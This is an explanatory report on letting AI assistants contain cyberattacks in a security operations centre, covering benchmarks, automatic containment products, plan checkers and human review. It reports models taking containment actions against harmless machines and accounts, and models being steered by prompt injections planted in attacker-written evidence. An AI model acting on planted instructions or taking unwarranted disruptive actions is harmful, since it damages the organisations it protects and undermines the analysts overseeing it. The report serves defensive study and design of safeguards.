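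Some products offer actions that are harder to reverse than they need to be. WatchGuard's cloud security product can automatically delete an attacker's account or disable it. Disabling keeps the attacker out and leaves the account intact, so there is little reason to give an assistant permission to delete. Microsoft lets analysts undo most automatic repairs, but not actions taken through Live Response, its tool for typing commands directly on a remote machine. If an assistant had access to Live Response, analysts would have no built-in way to undo its commands.

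### OpenSec: four models facing an active attacker

An assistant can recognise an attack and still cut off the wrong accounts or machines. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on simulated incidents of up to 15 steps, in which the attacker kept advancing while the assistant investigated. A second language model played the attacker and worked through five stages: sending a phishing email, using the stolen password, moving to another machine, reaching the data and trying to copy it out.

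The assistant could search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a website domain, reset a user's account or submit a final report. A program scored containment by the actions the assistant carried out, not those it only described. Each model played 40 episodes. The counts below follow from the percentages Barnes reports.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Average step of first action | Actions that followed a check of trusted evidence | Score |
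|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 4.1 | 37.5% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 9.0 | 54.2% | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 8.6 | 42.9% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 10.6 | 39.2% | 2.37 |

GPT-5.2 acted in every episode and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% and took a wrong action in 45%. Barnes found that all four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but cut off harmless targets as well as the right one. Barnes concludes that the models lacked restraint.

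Barnes calls Sonnet 4.5 partially calibrated because it investigated longer and made fewer mistakes. But it took a wrong action in 18 of the 25 episodes in which it acted (72%), compared with 70% for DeepSeek. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have avoided mistakes mainly by acting less often, and it took no containment action in 15 episodes.

GPT-5.2's haste also had an advantage, because its first action usually came before the attacker moved to a second machine. Sonnet 4.5 used about 70% of the available steps before acting. A SOC that could quickly undo a wrong action might prefer GPT-5.2's behaviour for laptops and Sonnet 4.5's for servers.

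The figures for wrong actions count episodes rather than individual actions, so they make the actions look less accurate than they were. Roughly 70% of the models' containment actions were correct, and this rate hardly differed between the four models.

#### How the scoring affects the results

An assistant gained one point for each correct containment action and lost half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit for each type of action. It lost nothing for failing to contain the attack, because Barnes wanted to measure whether assistants choose the right actions before testing whether they act often enough.

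Because penalties were limited, an assistant could score well by trying almost everything. DeepSeek scored highest despite taking a wrong action in 65% of its episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest such episodes and scored lowest. Barnes warns against using the total score to decide whether an assistant is ready for real work. A SOC would also need to know how many attacks each model stopped and how far the attacker had got by then.

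Depending on the model, the assistants opened trusted evidence about the machine, account or domain concerned before only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions. Checking this evidence doesn't guarantee a correct decision, but an assistant that hasn't done so has a weak basis for disconnecting a machine.

#### How much weight the test can bear

No human analysts took the test, so it can't show whether people would have done better with the same 15 steps. Newer models have since replaced all four tested. With only 40 episodes, Sonnet 4.5's underlying rate of episodes with wrong actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 60%. The test can still distinguish it from GPT-5.2, but can't reliably rank the two models in between. The paper lists only 20 scenarios at the difficulty level used for these episodes, so if each ran twice, the results are even less certain.

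The test's instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to act more often. Every episode also contained a real attack, so the test doesn't measure how often an assistant would disconnect something when nothing was wrong. In an ordinary SOC, where most alerts are harmless, the share of correct actions could be much lower than 70%.

Barnes also noticed that models were less likely to act when the evidence lacked realistic details about its source. A SOC that tests an assistant on simplified records could therefore overestimate how cautious the assistant will be in real use.

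Barnes trained a small version of Qwen3 directly on the scoring rules, but this didn't solve the problem. The model acted in 75% of episodes, taking a wrong action in 70% and a correct one in only 47.5%. It submitted its final report in a quarter of episodes. Barnes suggests first training a model on examples of good responses and adding explicit checks before it acts.

### Evidence written by the attacker

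An assistant investigating an attack has to read material that the attacker wrote, such as phishing emails and malicious files. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text to change what the assistant does. A successful injection during triage might produce a wrong verdict, but during containment it could make the assistant disconnect a healthy machine.

Barnes planted prompt injections in every OpenSec scenario. Obvious attempts rarely worked, and two of the four models resisted all of them. Attempts that fitted the context of the investigation worked best, influencing the models 15% to 25% of the time. More complex attempts succeeded at most 10% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 took wrong actions in the fewest episodes, but 20% of the attempts that fitted the context still influenced it, so caution about containment didn't reliably protect a model from manipulation.

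These rates are approximate because the scoring program counted an injection as successful if the assistant called a tool using a detail found only in the planted text, such as a machine name. This method could count an assistant as manipulated when it searched the logs for that name out of suspicion, and it would miss an assistant that the text persuaded to do nothing. A SOC should test whether planted text can trigger a harmful action and whether it can prevent a necessary one.

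#### Labelling what an outsider could have written

One defence is to label each piece of evidence by how much the assistant should trust it. OpenSec labels evidence as untrusted, corroborated or verified. In the payroll case, the text of the phishing email would be untrusted, while the sign-in service's record of the time and account would deserve more trust.

Labels need to apply to individual fields as well as whole sources, because a reliable server can record untrusted text that an outsider typed. If an assistant summarises an untrusted email, the summary should keep the email's label. Otherwise, a second assistant might treat the attacker's words as a colleague's finding.

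OpenSec's results suggest that labeling the evidence isn't enough. Three of the four models took most of their containment actions without first checking trusted evidence about the target, even though the evidence was labeled. Having an ordinary program enforce the labels is safer. For example, the program could refuse to isolate a laptop without a trusted record about that laptop. The language model then couldn't bypass the rule, even if it misread a label.

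#### Limiting what the assistant can do

Narrow permissions reduce the damage when a prompt injection succeeds. The part of an assistant that reads emails doesn't need the ability to disable accounts. It could pass a short list of facts to another part, which could act only on machines and accounts already linked to the incident. A program outside the language model should check that link, because an assistant that could freely add machines to the incident could get around the limit.

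The assistant should also have its own account with only the permissions it needs. If it uses an administrator's account, a successful injection may give the attacker control over everything the administrator can change. An assistant that can end sessions and disable ordinary staff accounts could have contained much of the payroll attack without being able to delete an account or change the firm's security settings.

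#### Asking for a second source

Corroboration means confirming a claim with evidence that the attacker is unlikely to control. An email and its attachment count as one source because the same person may have written both. In the payroll case, the sign-in from abroad and the file server's record of unusual copying would support each other much better.

The evidence required for a containment action should depend on how much harm the action could do. Ending a clerk's sessions at 2 a.m. does little harm, so one strong signal could be enough. Disconnecting a payroll server should require independent evidence that an attacker controls the server itself, because someone can copy its files using only a stolen account.

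Requiring corroboration can also slow the response. Logs may arrive late or be missing, and an attacker who has disabled logging could prevent the second check from ever succeeding. When that happens, the assistant should alert a person or take a low-impact action that it can reverse. If it waits, the attacker can delay containment by removing evidence.

### Automatic containment already in use

Some companies already let software contain attacks without approval. Microsoft's system, called automatic attack disruption, combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications, works out which of them the attacker is using, and cuts those off. The automatic actions Microsoft lists include isolating a device, blocking other machines' traffic to and from it, and disabling a user's account.

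The system can also leave an account enabled but block the kinds of connection that attackers use to spread. The user can then continue more of their normal work, although existing remote sessions and the programs running in them are closed. For some essential servers, such as those that check sign-ins, the system blocks only particular types and directions of traffic.

Automatic isolation is a recent addition, and Microsoft currently limits it to workstations. In one case at QNET, a direct-selling company, the system isolated a workstation 128 seconds after the first serious alert. The decision took 102 seconds, starting the action took 14 and completing it took 12.

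Microsoft says the attack did not spread and that it saw no further malicious activity. But the 128 seconds don't include the time before the alert, and Microsoft's account is inconsistent about how long that was. In its timeline, the malicious file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, but elsewhere in the account it was opened at about 09:23, when the alert fired. The attacker may therefore have had a few seconds or most of an hour before the alert. This is also a single success chosen by the seller, so it can't show how often the system isolates a clean machine.

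#### What 99% confidence means

Microsoft requires at least 99% confidence for automatic containment. It defines confidence as a detector's precision, and says it measures this on real customer data. Microsoft first runs new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually.

A major strength of the 99% precision figure is that it comes from real data, so it already reflects how rare attacks are. If it also holds for individual actions, only about one in 100 would be wrong, compared with roughly three in ten in OpenSec. At that precision, waiting for approval before isolating a laptop would rarely be worthwhile under the break-even formula.

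However, a system can correctly detect an attack but disconnect a harmless machine along with the compromised one, as the models in OpenSec did. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether this counts as an error. The figure is also an average, so a company with unusual software could see far more mistakes than others. Precision also doesn't measure missed attacks, so a system could reach 99% by acting only on the most obvious ones.

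Microsoft uses a mixture of specialised methods, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, so the figure also isn't evidence that a general-purpose language model can contain attacks safely. A SOC that connects a chatbot to the same isolation command won't get the same precision.

#### Releasing what the system has cut off

Staff can see the automatic actions on the incident page and undo them there or from a central list. Microsoft advises them to finish the investigation before undoing anything, since releasing a machine or account too early could let the attacker resume. The central list records past actions but doesn't show whether each restriction is still active. Microsoft is testing a separate view that does, which would help a team that has to deal with many actions at once.

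Restrictions on an account's connections end automatically within five days. This limits the harm from an unnoticed mistake, but it could also let an attacker back in if the team hasn't finished its response by then. Releasing an account sooner requires Microsoft's Global Administrator role, which the company advises customers to reserve for emergencies, so a night-shift analyst probably doesn't have it. A SOC should check who on each shift can release accounts before an incident happens, because a restriction may stay in place until morning if nobody on duty can lift it.

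#### Blackpoint's identity agent

Blackpoint Cyber provides security monitoring through IT firms that serve many smaller businesses. In July 2026, it released an agent to contain attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. When the agent's confidence is high enough, it suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends open sessions and records its reasoning. It passes other cases to an analyst. Blackpoint Cyber (2026) reports an average containment time of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds.

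The combination of actions suits stolen accounts well. Blackpoint ran the agent alongside its analysts until the agent's decisions consistently matched theirs, and still retrains it on their decisions. That is a sensible way to introduce it, but analysts can be wrong, and an agent that keeps changing needs continued testing.

Blackpoint Cyber gives much less evidence of reliability than of speed. It doesn't publish the confidence threshold, the share of suspensions that were mistaken or the procedure for restoring an account. Its two announcements also describe the training data differently. *The Clock Is Ticking* refers to millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, while a press release from the same day refers to nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. A customer should ask how many accounts were wrongly suspended and how long each suspension lasted.

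Organisations may also acquire automatic controls without separately deciding to adopt them. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), the company's new vulnerability shielding is on by default, although still in preview. It uses AI to choose temporary protections for systems that lack a security fix, and applies them on its own during an attack. A SOC needs to check what its existing products can do before it decides how much authority to give a new assistant.

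### When security software causes the outage

Security software has disrupted legitimate systems many times. Three well-known cases, none involving a language model, show why a quick correction may not end the damage.

In April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software mistook an essential Windows XP file for a virus because an update contained a faulty signature, a pattern used to recognise malicious files. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, which made it hard to send them a repair.

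In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted shortcuts from users' desktops and Start menus. The programs were still installed, but many people couldn't find them. Microsoft withdrew the rule the same day, but this didn't restore the shortcuts, so the company had to publish tools to recreate them.

The largest case came in July 2024, when a CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike uses machine learning to detect attacks, but a conventional software fault caused the crashes. The new detection content required 21 inputs, and the program supplied 20.

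CrowdStrike's software crashed the machines by accident, while McAfee's and Microsoft's wrongly flagged harmless files as malicious and acted on them. An assistant that isolates healthy machines would be making a similar error to McAfee's and Microsoft's software. Well-documented outages of this kind caused by language-model agents are hard to find, but that is weak evidence of safety, because few organisations have let such agents act alone for long and companies have little reason to publicise their mistakes.

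### Keeping a wrong action small

All three outages spread because the same fault reached many machines before anyone stopped it. An assistant could cause a similar outage if a new model or changed instructions made it misread a common event. A SOC can reduce this risk by trying each change on a few machines first, as Microsoft does with new detectors, and by limiting how many machines the assistant can cut off in a given period.

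In the earlier example of 500 clean laptops, a limit of ten isolations before a person has to step in would cut the loss from $10 million to $200,000. The limit would also slow the response to a real attack on hundreds of machines, so the system should page someone as soon as the assistant reaches it. An ordinary program has to enforce the limit, because an assistant that has misjudged hundreds of machines may also misjudge whether to stop.

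Actions that affect several systems need the same care. In October 2026, Microsoft scheduled the release of a feature that lets analysts disable all of a person's supported accounts at once, including those in Google Workspace and Salesforce. This could shut out an attacker before they switch to another account, but if the analysts' suspicion is wrong, it could stop an employee from doing any work.

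Exempting important machines is another way to limit damage. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, devices and addresses from automatic containment, but advises against it because exclusions weaken the protection. The engineering firm may still have good reason to exclude the payroll server if someone can quickly decide at night whether to isolate it. Without such a person, an attacker on that server could continue until morning.

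Attackers' use of AI makes these preparations more urgent. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes many intrusions in the United States in which attackers used language-model agents to work faster and reach more targets. CISA tells organisations to name the people who may carry out pre-approved and pre-tested containment actions.

The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* also recommends deciding which actions can run automatically and under what conditions. It suggests choosing one essential service and one everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, then testing each protection and repeating the task to check that the service still works. The engineering firm could do this on a quiet afternoon by disconnecting a test copy of its payroll server, reconnecting it and running a trial payroll. If the trial fails, the firm will know about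 the problem before an assistant disconnects the real server with payday four hours away.

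## Checking a response plan before anyone carries it out

Mistakes in a response plan do no harm until someone acts on them, so a SOC has a chance to catch them first. In OpenSec, models that had identified the real threat still cut off harmless targets, so a plan needs checking even when the assistant has identified the threat correctly. An ordinary program can check a plan against written rules in a fraction of a second, and it can also hold the plan back when the model's predictions about it conflict.

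### Checking a plan against fixed rules

Restoring a server from a backup gets people working again, but it can erase evidence of what the attacker did. Many organisations therefore require staff to collect evidence and get approval before restoring a server. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks whether an assistant's plan follows such rules. The assistant reads an incident record and must choose its recommendations from a catalogue of five actions, none of which it can carry out itself.

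| Action | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| Collect forensic evidence | None of its own, but it must come before any restoration |
| Isolate a machine | Required if the logs show a certain kind of remote control; needs approval |
| Reset administrator passwords | None |
| Block an outside address | None |
| Restore a machine | Evidence must come first; needs approval |

The table contains three types of rule, and the program corrects violations of each. If a required step is missing, the program adds it. If an action needs another one before it, the program inserts the earlier action. If an action needs approval and the record contains no approval, the program removes the action.

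Suppose an assistant's whole plan is to restore a machine. The program first checks for missing required steps and finds none. The plan doesn't include collecting evidence before the restoration, so the program inserts that step. Finally, the program removes the restoration because it has no approval. The analyst receives a plan with one step, collecting evidence, and a record of both violations. The analyst needs the record because someone still has to restore the machine eventually, and the corrected plan no longer includes that step.

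Barbieri and colleagues considered using a second language model as the checker, but chose fixed rules because rules produce the same result every time and leave a record that others can audit.

#### Results on 200 real incidents

Barbieri and colleagues tested the program in May 2026 on 200 closed incidents from a financial company's SOC, most of them involving malware or suspicious activity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each drafted two plans per incident, one with the rules written into the prompt and one without, which made 800 plans.

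| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the prompt | Plans that broke a rule, with the rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made GPT-5.2 slightly more compliant and Sonnet 4.6 much less compliant. Every violation was a missing approval. The program removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations).

The rules had the opposite effect on Sonnet 4.6. With the rules in the prompt, the number of its plans that included a restoration rose from 65 to 173. The study doesn't establish why. The rules describe collecting evidence and then restoring the machine, which may have prompted the model to propose both. The plans were also bare lists of actions, so a model apparently had no way to write "restore the machine once a manager agrees". An analyst might have found many of these plans reasonable. Even so,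 a SOC can't assume that a model will follow a rule just because it is in the prompt.

The rules on required steps and order were never triggered, because no incident contained the commands that would have made isolation compulsory and no plan put restoration before evidence. Barbieri and colleagues tested these types of rule separately, with a larger set of 14 actions and 18 rules, and the program made the right kinds of correction. This test shows that the software works, but not how often real plans need such corrections.

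#### Comparison with the analysts

The plans of the human analysts who had handled the same 200 incidents broke no rules, but they had almost no opportunity to break any. Barbieri and colleagues reconstructed these plans from the tasks that the analysts had recorded, none of which was a restoration. The researchers also had no approval logs, so they presumed that the analysts had approval for the machines they isolated.

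The finding that removing 466 actions made no plan worse has a similar weakness. Barbieri and colleagues judged this by recall, the share of the analyst's steps that also appeared in the model's plan. Recall didn't fall for any plan, but it couldn't have, because none of the removed actions was in the analyst's record for the same incident. Recall would have been the same even if the company had needed some of the removed restorations.

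In a live incident, the assistant drafts its plan before anyone has approved any action. The analysts isolated a machine in nearly all of the 200 incidents, so a program that deleted every unapproved isolation would remove containment from almost every plan. A SOC would do better to keep the step and mark it as waiting for approval, and the program has a setting for this. Barbieri and colleagues calculated that, with the rules in Sonnet 4.6's prompt, about 67% of the model's proposed steps matched the analysts' when the program kept unapproved actions, compared with 93% when it removed them. The analyst would have more to read, but could still approve a necessary step.

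The program had no rule to catch the models' largest omission. Analysts reset administrator passwords in nearly every incident, but the models left this step out about two-thirds of the time. A plan could therefore pass every check and still let an attacker keep using a stolen administrator password.

### Rules that depend on the machine

The program in SOCpilot applies the same approval rule to every machine, whether it is a laptop or the server that checks everyone's sign-ins. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes a checker called Agent-Lock that looks up the machine before deciding. The assistant must fill in a form with the action, its target, the evidence for it and a way to undo it. The checker then consults the organisation's inventory, staff directory and calendar of planned maintenance, and counts the assistant's recent disruptive actions. It allows the action, blocks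 it or refers it to a person. If a machine is missing from the inventory, the checker treats it as critical.

Addington tested this on 50 invented cases, running each five times with GPT-4 as the assistant. Without the checker, the assistant carried out a harmful or incorrect action in 14% of the runs where the activity was unusual but mostly harmless, and in 22% of the runs where an attacker had planted instructions or faked evidence against an internal machine. With the checker, both figures fell to zero. The checker also blocked 6% of the correct responses to real threats and added about 54 milliseconds to each decision.

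Checking the source of the evidence provided much of the protection against planted instructions. No planted instructions succeeded with that check on, but 8 of 10 did when Addington turned it off, even though the assistant had filled in the form properly. This supports having an ordinary program enforce labels on untrusted evidence.

The test was small, and the person who designed the rules also designed the cases. The rules also block every attempt to isolate a critical server, even when an attacker controls it, a drawback that the results don't show. A blocked action returns an error to the assistant without alerting anyone, so a SOC that adopts such a rule should have it page a person. The inventory data can be nearly two hours old, because the program copies it hourly and then stores each answer for up to an hour. Addington also acknowledges that a missing rule leaves a gap in the checks.

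### Abstaining when predictions conflict

A plan can follow every rule and still be useless, for example if it patches a weakness that the attacker never used. No short list of rules can cover all such mistakes. In February 2026, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, proposed using disagreement among a model's predictions as a warning sign. Their method chooses one action at a time:

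1. The model proposes several possible next actions.
2. For each action, the model predicts how much longer the recovery would take afterwards.
3. A program calculates how consistent the predictions are.
4. If they are consistent enough, the program picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.
5. If they aren't, the program abstains. It gets feedback on the action it would have picked, adds the feedback to the model's prompt and returns to the first step.

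The feedback can come from a security expert or from trying the action on a simulated copy of the network, called a digital twin.

The consistency score is

consistency = exp(−β × variance).

The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, and β is a positive number that sets how heavily the formula penalises disagreement. The score is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out.

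Suppose an assistant proposes three actions for the payroll break-in, with predicted recovery times of 8, 12 and 16 hours. The mean is 12, and the squared distances from it are 16, 0 and 16, so the variance is about 10.7. If β is 0.1, the score is exp(−1.07), or about 0.34. If the predictions were 11, 12 and 13 hours, the variance would be about 0.67 and the score about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would abstain in the first case and choose the action with the 11-hour prediction in the second.

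The formula may also lead to abstention when the model has correctly identified the best action. In this example, the model may be right that one action leads to recovery in 8 hours and another in 16, but the formula can't distinguish a real difference between the actions from confusion. Asking the model to predict the outcome of the same action several times would test more directly whether it is guessing.

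The score also depends on the unit of time. In minutes, the predictions of 11, 12 and 13 hours would have a variance of 2,400 and a score of practically zero, so a SOC has to choose β to suit its unit. Hammar and colleagues counted remaining actions instead of hours, and used three candidate actions, a β of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.9. With these settings, predictions of 5, 5 and 6 remaining actions score only 0.82, which is below the threshold, so if the predictions are whole numbers, the program acts only when all three are identical.

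#### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, a SOC collects cases in which the program would have picked a bad action, meaning one that doesn't shorten the expected recovery. It calculates the consistency score for each case and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For *n* cases and a target of κ, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − κ), with the position rounded up to a whole number.

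With 99 cases and a target of 5%, that is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new bad action resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions below, between or above the 99 existing scores. Five of those positions are above the 95th score, so the program has at most a 5% chance of acting.

The method needs more cases for stricter targets, with at least 19 for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, it can meet the target only by always abstaining. Hammar and colleagues produced 100 cases by giving the model example incidents and checking by hand which of its proposed actions were bad. A SOC could do the same with its own past incidents, although checking 999 bad proposals would take analysts a long time.

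#### What the 5% guarantee covers

The guarantee limits how often the program acts when the action it would pick is bad. It doesn't mean that 95% of the actions it takes are good, because that share also depends on how often the model proposes bad actions and how often the program lets good ones through.

| Proposals that are bad | Good proposals the program acts on | Actions taken that are bad |
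|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |

The program acts on 5% of bad proposals in every row. In the last row, a third of its actions are still bad because it also rejects most good proposals. A SOC therefore needs to measure how often the program acts on good proposals before relying on the guarantee.

Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. The guarantee covers one set of proposals, but the program requests another set each time it abstains. If the model kept proposing bad actions and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 14% after three attempts and 40% after ten. Feedback should improve later proposals, but it also changes the prompt, so later proposals may no longer resemble the cases used to set the threshold. A simple precaution is to limit the number of attempts and then pass the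 decision to a person.

The guarantee also assumes that new incidents resemble the old cases. A new kind of attack, a different model or a reorganised network could break this assumption without visible signs. A SOC that changes its assistant's model should set the threshold again from new examples.

#### Mistakes that a model repeats

Disagreement can reveal that a model is guessing, but it doesn't expose errors the model makes consistently. In the payroll case, the model might overlook the attacker's second phone in all three actions it proposes and predict similar recovery times for each. The consistency score would then be high, so the program would act.

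Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models the same trivia and science questions up to 16 times. When a model gave the same wrong answer every time, a detector that looks for disagreement between answers did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones. The models are now old, but the weakness comes from the detection method and will affect newer models too. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, similarly found that common methods for detecting false answers mostly detect inconsistent ones.

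Some evidence also suggests that a more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with their own earlier output when asked to judge it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical errors that doctors had confirmed. This correlation across ten models in another field doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a good reason not to choose an assistant for its self-agreement.

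A second model may catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model always got wrong. A SOC could therefore have a model from another developer review the plan, though this would help less if both models lacked the same log.

#### Results on recorded incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested their method on 25 incidents from four public data sets, using a small DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters that they had trained further on incident response. Their method took an average of 12.0 actions to recover from an incident, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. They report recovery up to 30% faster than with the larger models. Newer models have since replaced all three.

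"Faster" here means fewer actions, so a plan with five one-minute steps would score worse than one with three day-long steps. The comparison also doesn't show that a small model is better at planning than a large one, because it was between a complete system, which received written explanations of why its proposals would or wouldn't work, and models working without that system.

Without abstention, the share of bad actions rose from 2% to 6%. Abstention did less to shorten the plans than the predictions and the feedback did. When Hammar and colleagues removed both the predictions and the feedback, the average plan grew from 12 actions to 21. About half of the program's requests for feedback were unnecessary, which could be a burden if each one meant waking an expert.

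Predicting several steps ahead also takes time. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li built a related planner with a model of the same size, which took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan. Breakout takes 29 minutes on average, so a SOC would need to contain many attacks before such a plan was ready.

### Trying a plan on a copy of the network

Engineers can test a command on a simulated copy of the network before anyone runs it on the real one. They can build the copy by taking snapshots of the affected machines and starting them in an isolated environment. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) used such a copy to test an assistant's actions on a network with five servers. Their system recovered from about 90% of simulated attacks, while none of the general-purpose models they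 compared it with, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reached 75%. Its actions also took 15.1% less time to run than those models' actions, not counting the time spent planning and testing.

Gao, Chen and Li (2026) also measured planning time in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*. They built a copy of a network with about 33 components, such as servers and routers. A language model writes commands to carry out each proposed action and commands to confirm that it worked. The system first checks that the files, services and network connections named in the commands exist, then runs the commands in the copy and checks the result. If either check fails, the system rejects the action and returns the copy to its earlier state before trying another, so that one action does not affect the test of the next.

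| Simulated attacker | Recoveries that succeeded, with the system | Recoveries that succeeded, best other model | Planning time, with the system | Planning time, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 29–34 minutes |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 71–83 minutes |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 77–90 minutes |

The other models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Against the novice attacker, the system's commands ran in 44 seconds and GPT-5.5's in 67, but the system took 51 minutes longer to plan. Its higher success rate is a better reason to use it than its faster execution.

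That success rate probably overstates how well the system would do on a real network. A recovery counted as successful if its commands passed the checks in the copy of the network, and the system had used the same copy to choose those commands. A fairer test would run the final plan on a network the system had never seen.

A plan can also pass its test in the copy without dealing with the whole attack. The system works out what the attacker did, replays that attack in the copy and revises its account once if the effects don't match the real evidence. In the novice scenario, it identified only about 60% of the attacker's actions on average after this revision, yet 90% of recoveries counted as successful. This suggests testing in the copy is better at catching commands that fail than steps the plan left out.

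The planning times make this kind of testing unsuitable for urgent containment. It is better suited to later work, such as removing footholds and restoring servers, when the attacker no longer has access and a failed command could cause another outage. The SOC must also keep the copy off the internet, since a snapshot of a compromised machine contains malware that may try to contact the attacker.

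The SOC may not be able to copy every system involved in an attack. If the engineering firm in the payroll case uses an outside company's sign-in service, that service holds the registration of the attacker's second phone. A copy of the firm's own servers wouldn't include it, so a recovery plan could pass every test on that copy and still leave the phone registered.

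## What human reviewers catch and miss

When a program holds back a faulty plan, a person still has to decide what to do with it. People also approve isolations and, in some SOCs, recheck alerts that an assistant has dismissed. The break-even calculations for approval gates rest on the assumption that a reviewer would stop half of an assistant's wrong isolations. Few experiments have measured what security analysts catch. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how trust signals affect analysts' decisions "scant". Much of the evidence therefore comes from medicine, the military and ordinary volunteers.

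### Why checking a machine is hard

Long before language models, engineers automated factories and aircraft and left people to watch the machines and take over when they failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly placed to do this job. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. They also stop checking a system closely once it has worked well for a long time. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

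A SOC assistant creates the same conditions. In the earlier example with a 0.1% base rate, one dismissed alert in 2,450 came from an attack. An analyst who rechecks dismissals would see thousands of correct ones between mistakes, and a more accurate assistant would make mistakes even rarer.

Taking over from an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An analyst who wakes at 2 a.m. to approve an isolation has not had that time. Skills fade without use, and the person who takes over needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

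Later researchers named two of these problems complacency and automation bias. Complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It can lead an analyst to make an error of commission by following bad advice, such as approving a mistaken isolation, or an error of omission by overlooking something the assistant never mentioned, such as the attacker's second phone.

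Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both problems. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do throughout a SOC shift. They also concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that simple practice or training doesn't remove the problem. Decades of research therefore support the SOC practitioners who worried more about over-reliance than about invented facts.

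### A trial with 167 analysts

The strongest evidence from security is a randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, which sorts suspicious emails that employees have reported. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to judge 25 emails each as malicious or not. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial assigned analysts at random to three groups:

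- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first.
- The Blind group (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

The emails came from a pool of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for the analysts to catch. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Analysts in the Aware group saw a plausible explanation with each false verdict. Bono told this group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% of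 the time. These rates matched the planted errors.

Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent as without it. That figure applies when the agent makes no mistakes, 12% of emails are malicious, and analysts never open emails the agent has cleared, which is how the product works. If the agent makes mistakes at the planted rates and 20% of emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1 times. Roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from skipping the cleared emails, and the rest from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

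All the analysts in the trial also judged the emails that the agent had cleared, so Bono could measure how the verdicts affected them.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group correct | Aware group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Wrong ("malicious") | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Wrong ("not malicious") | 83% | 54% |

When the AI agent wrongly judged an attack email "not malicious", 46% of the analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of analysts working without AI (about 9 of 52). Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

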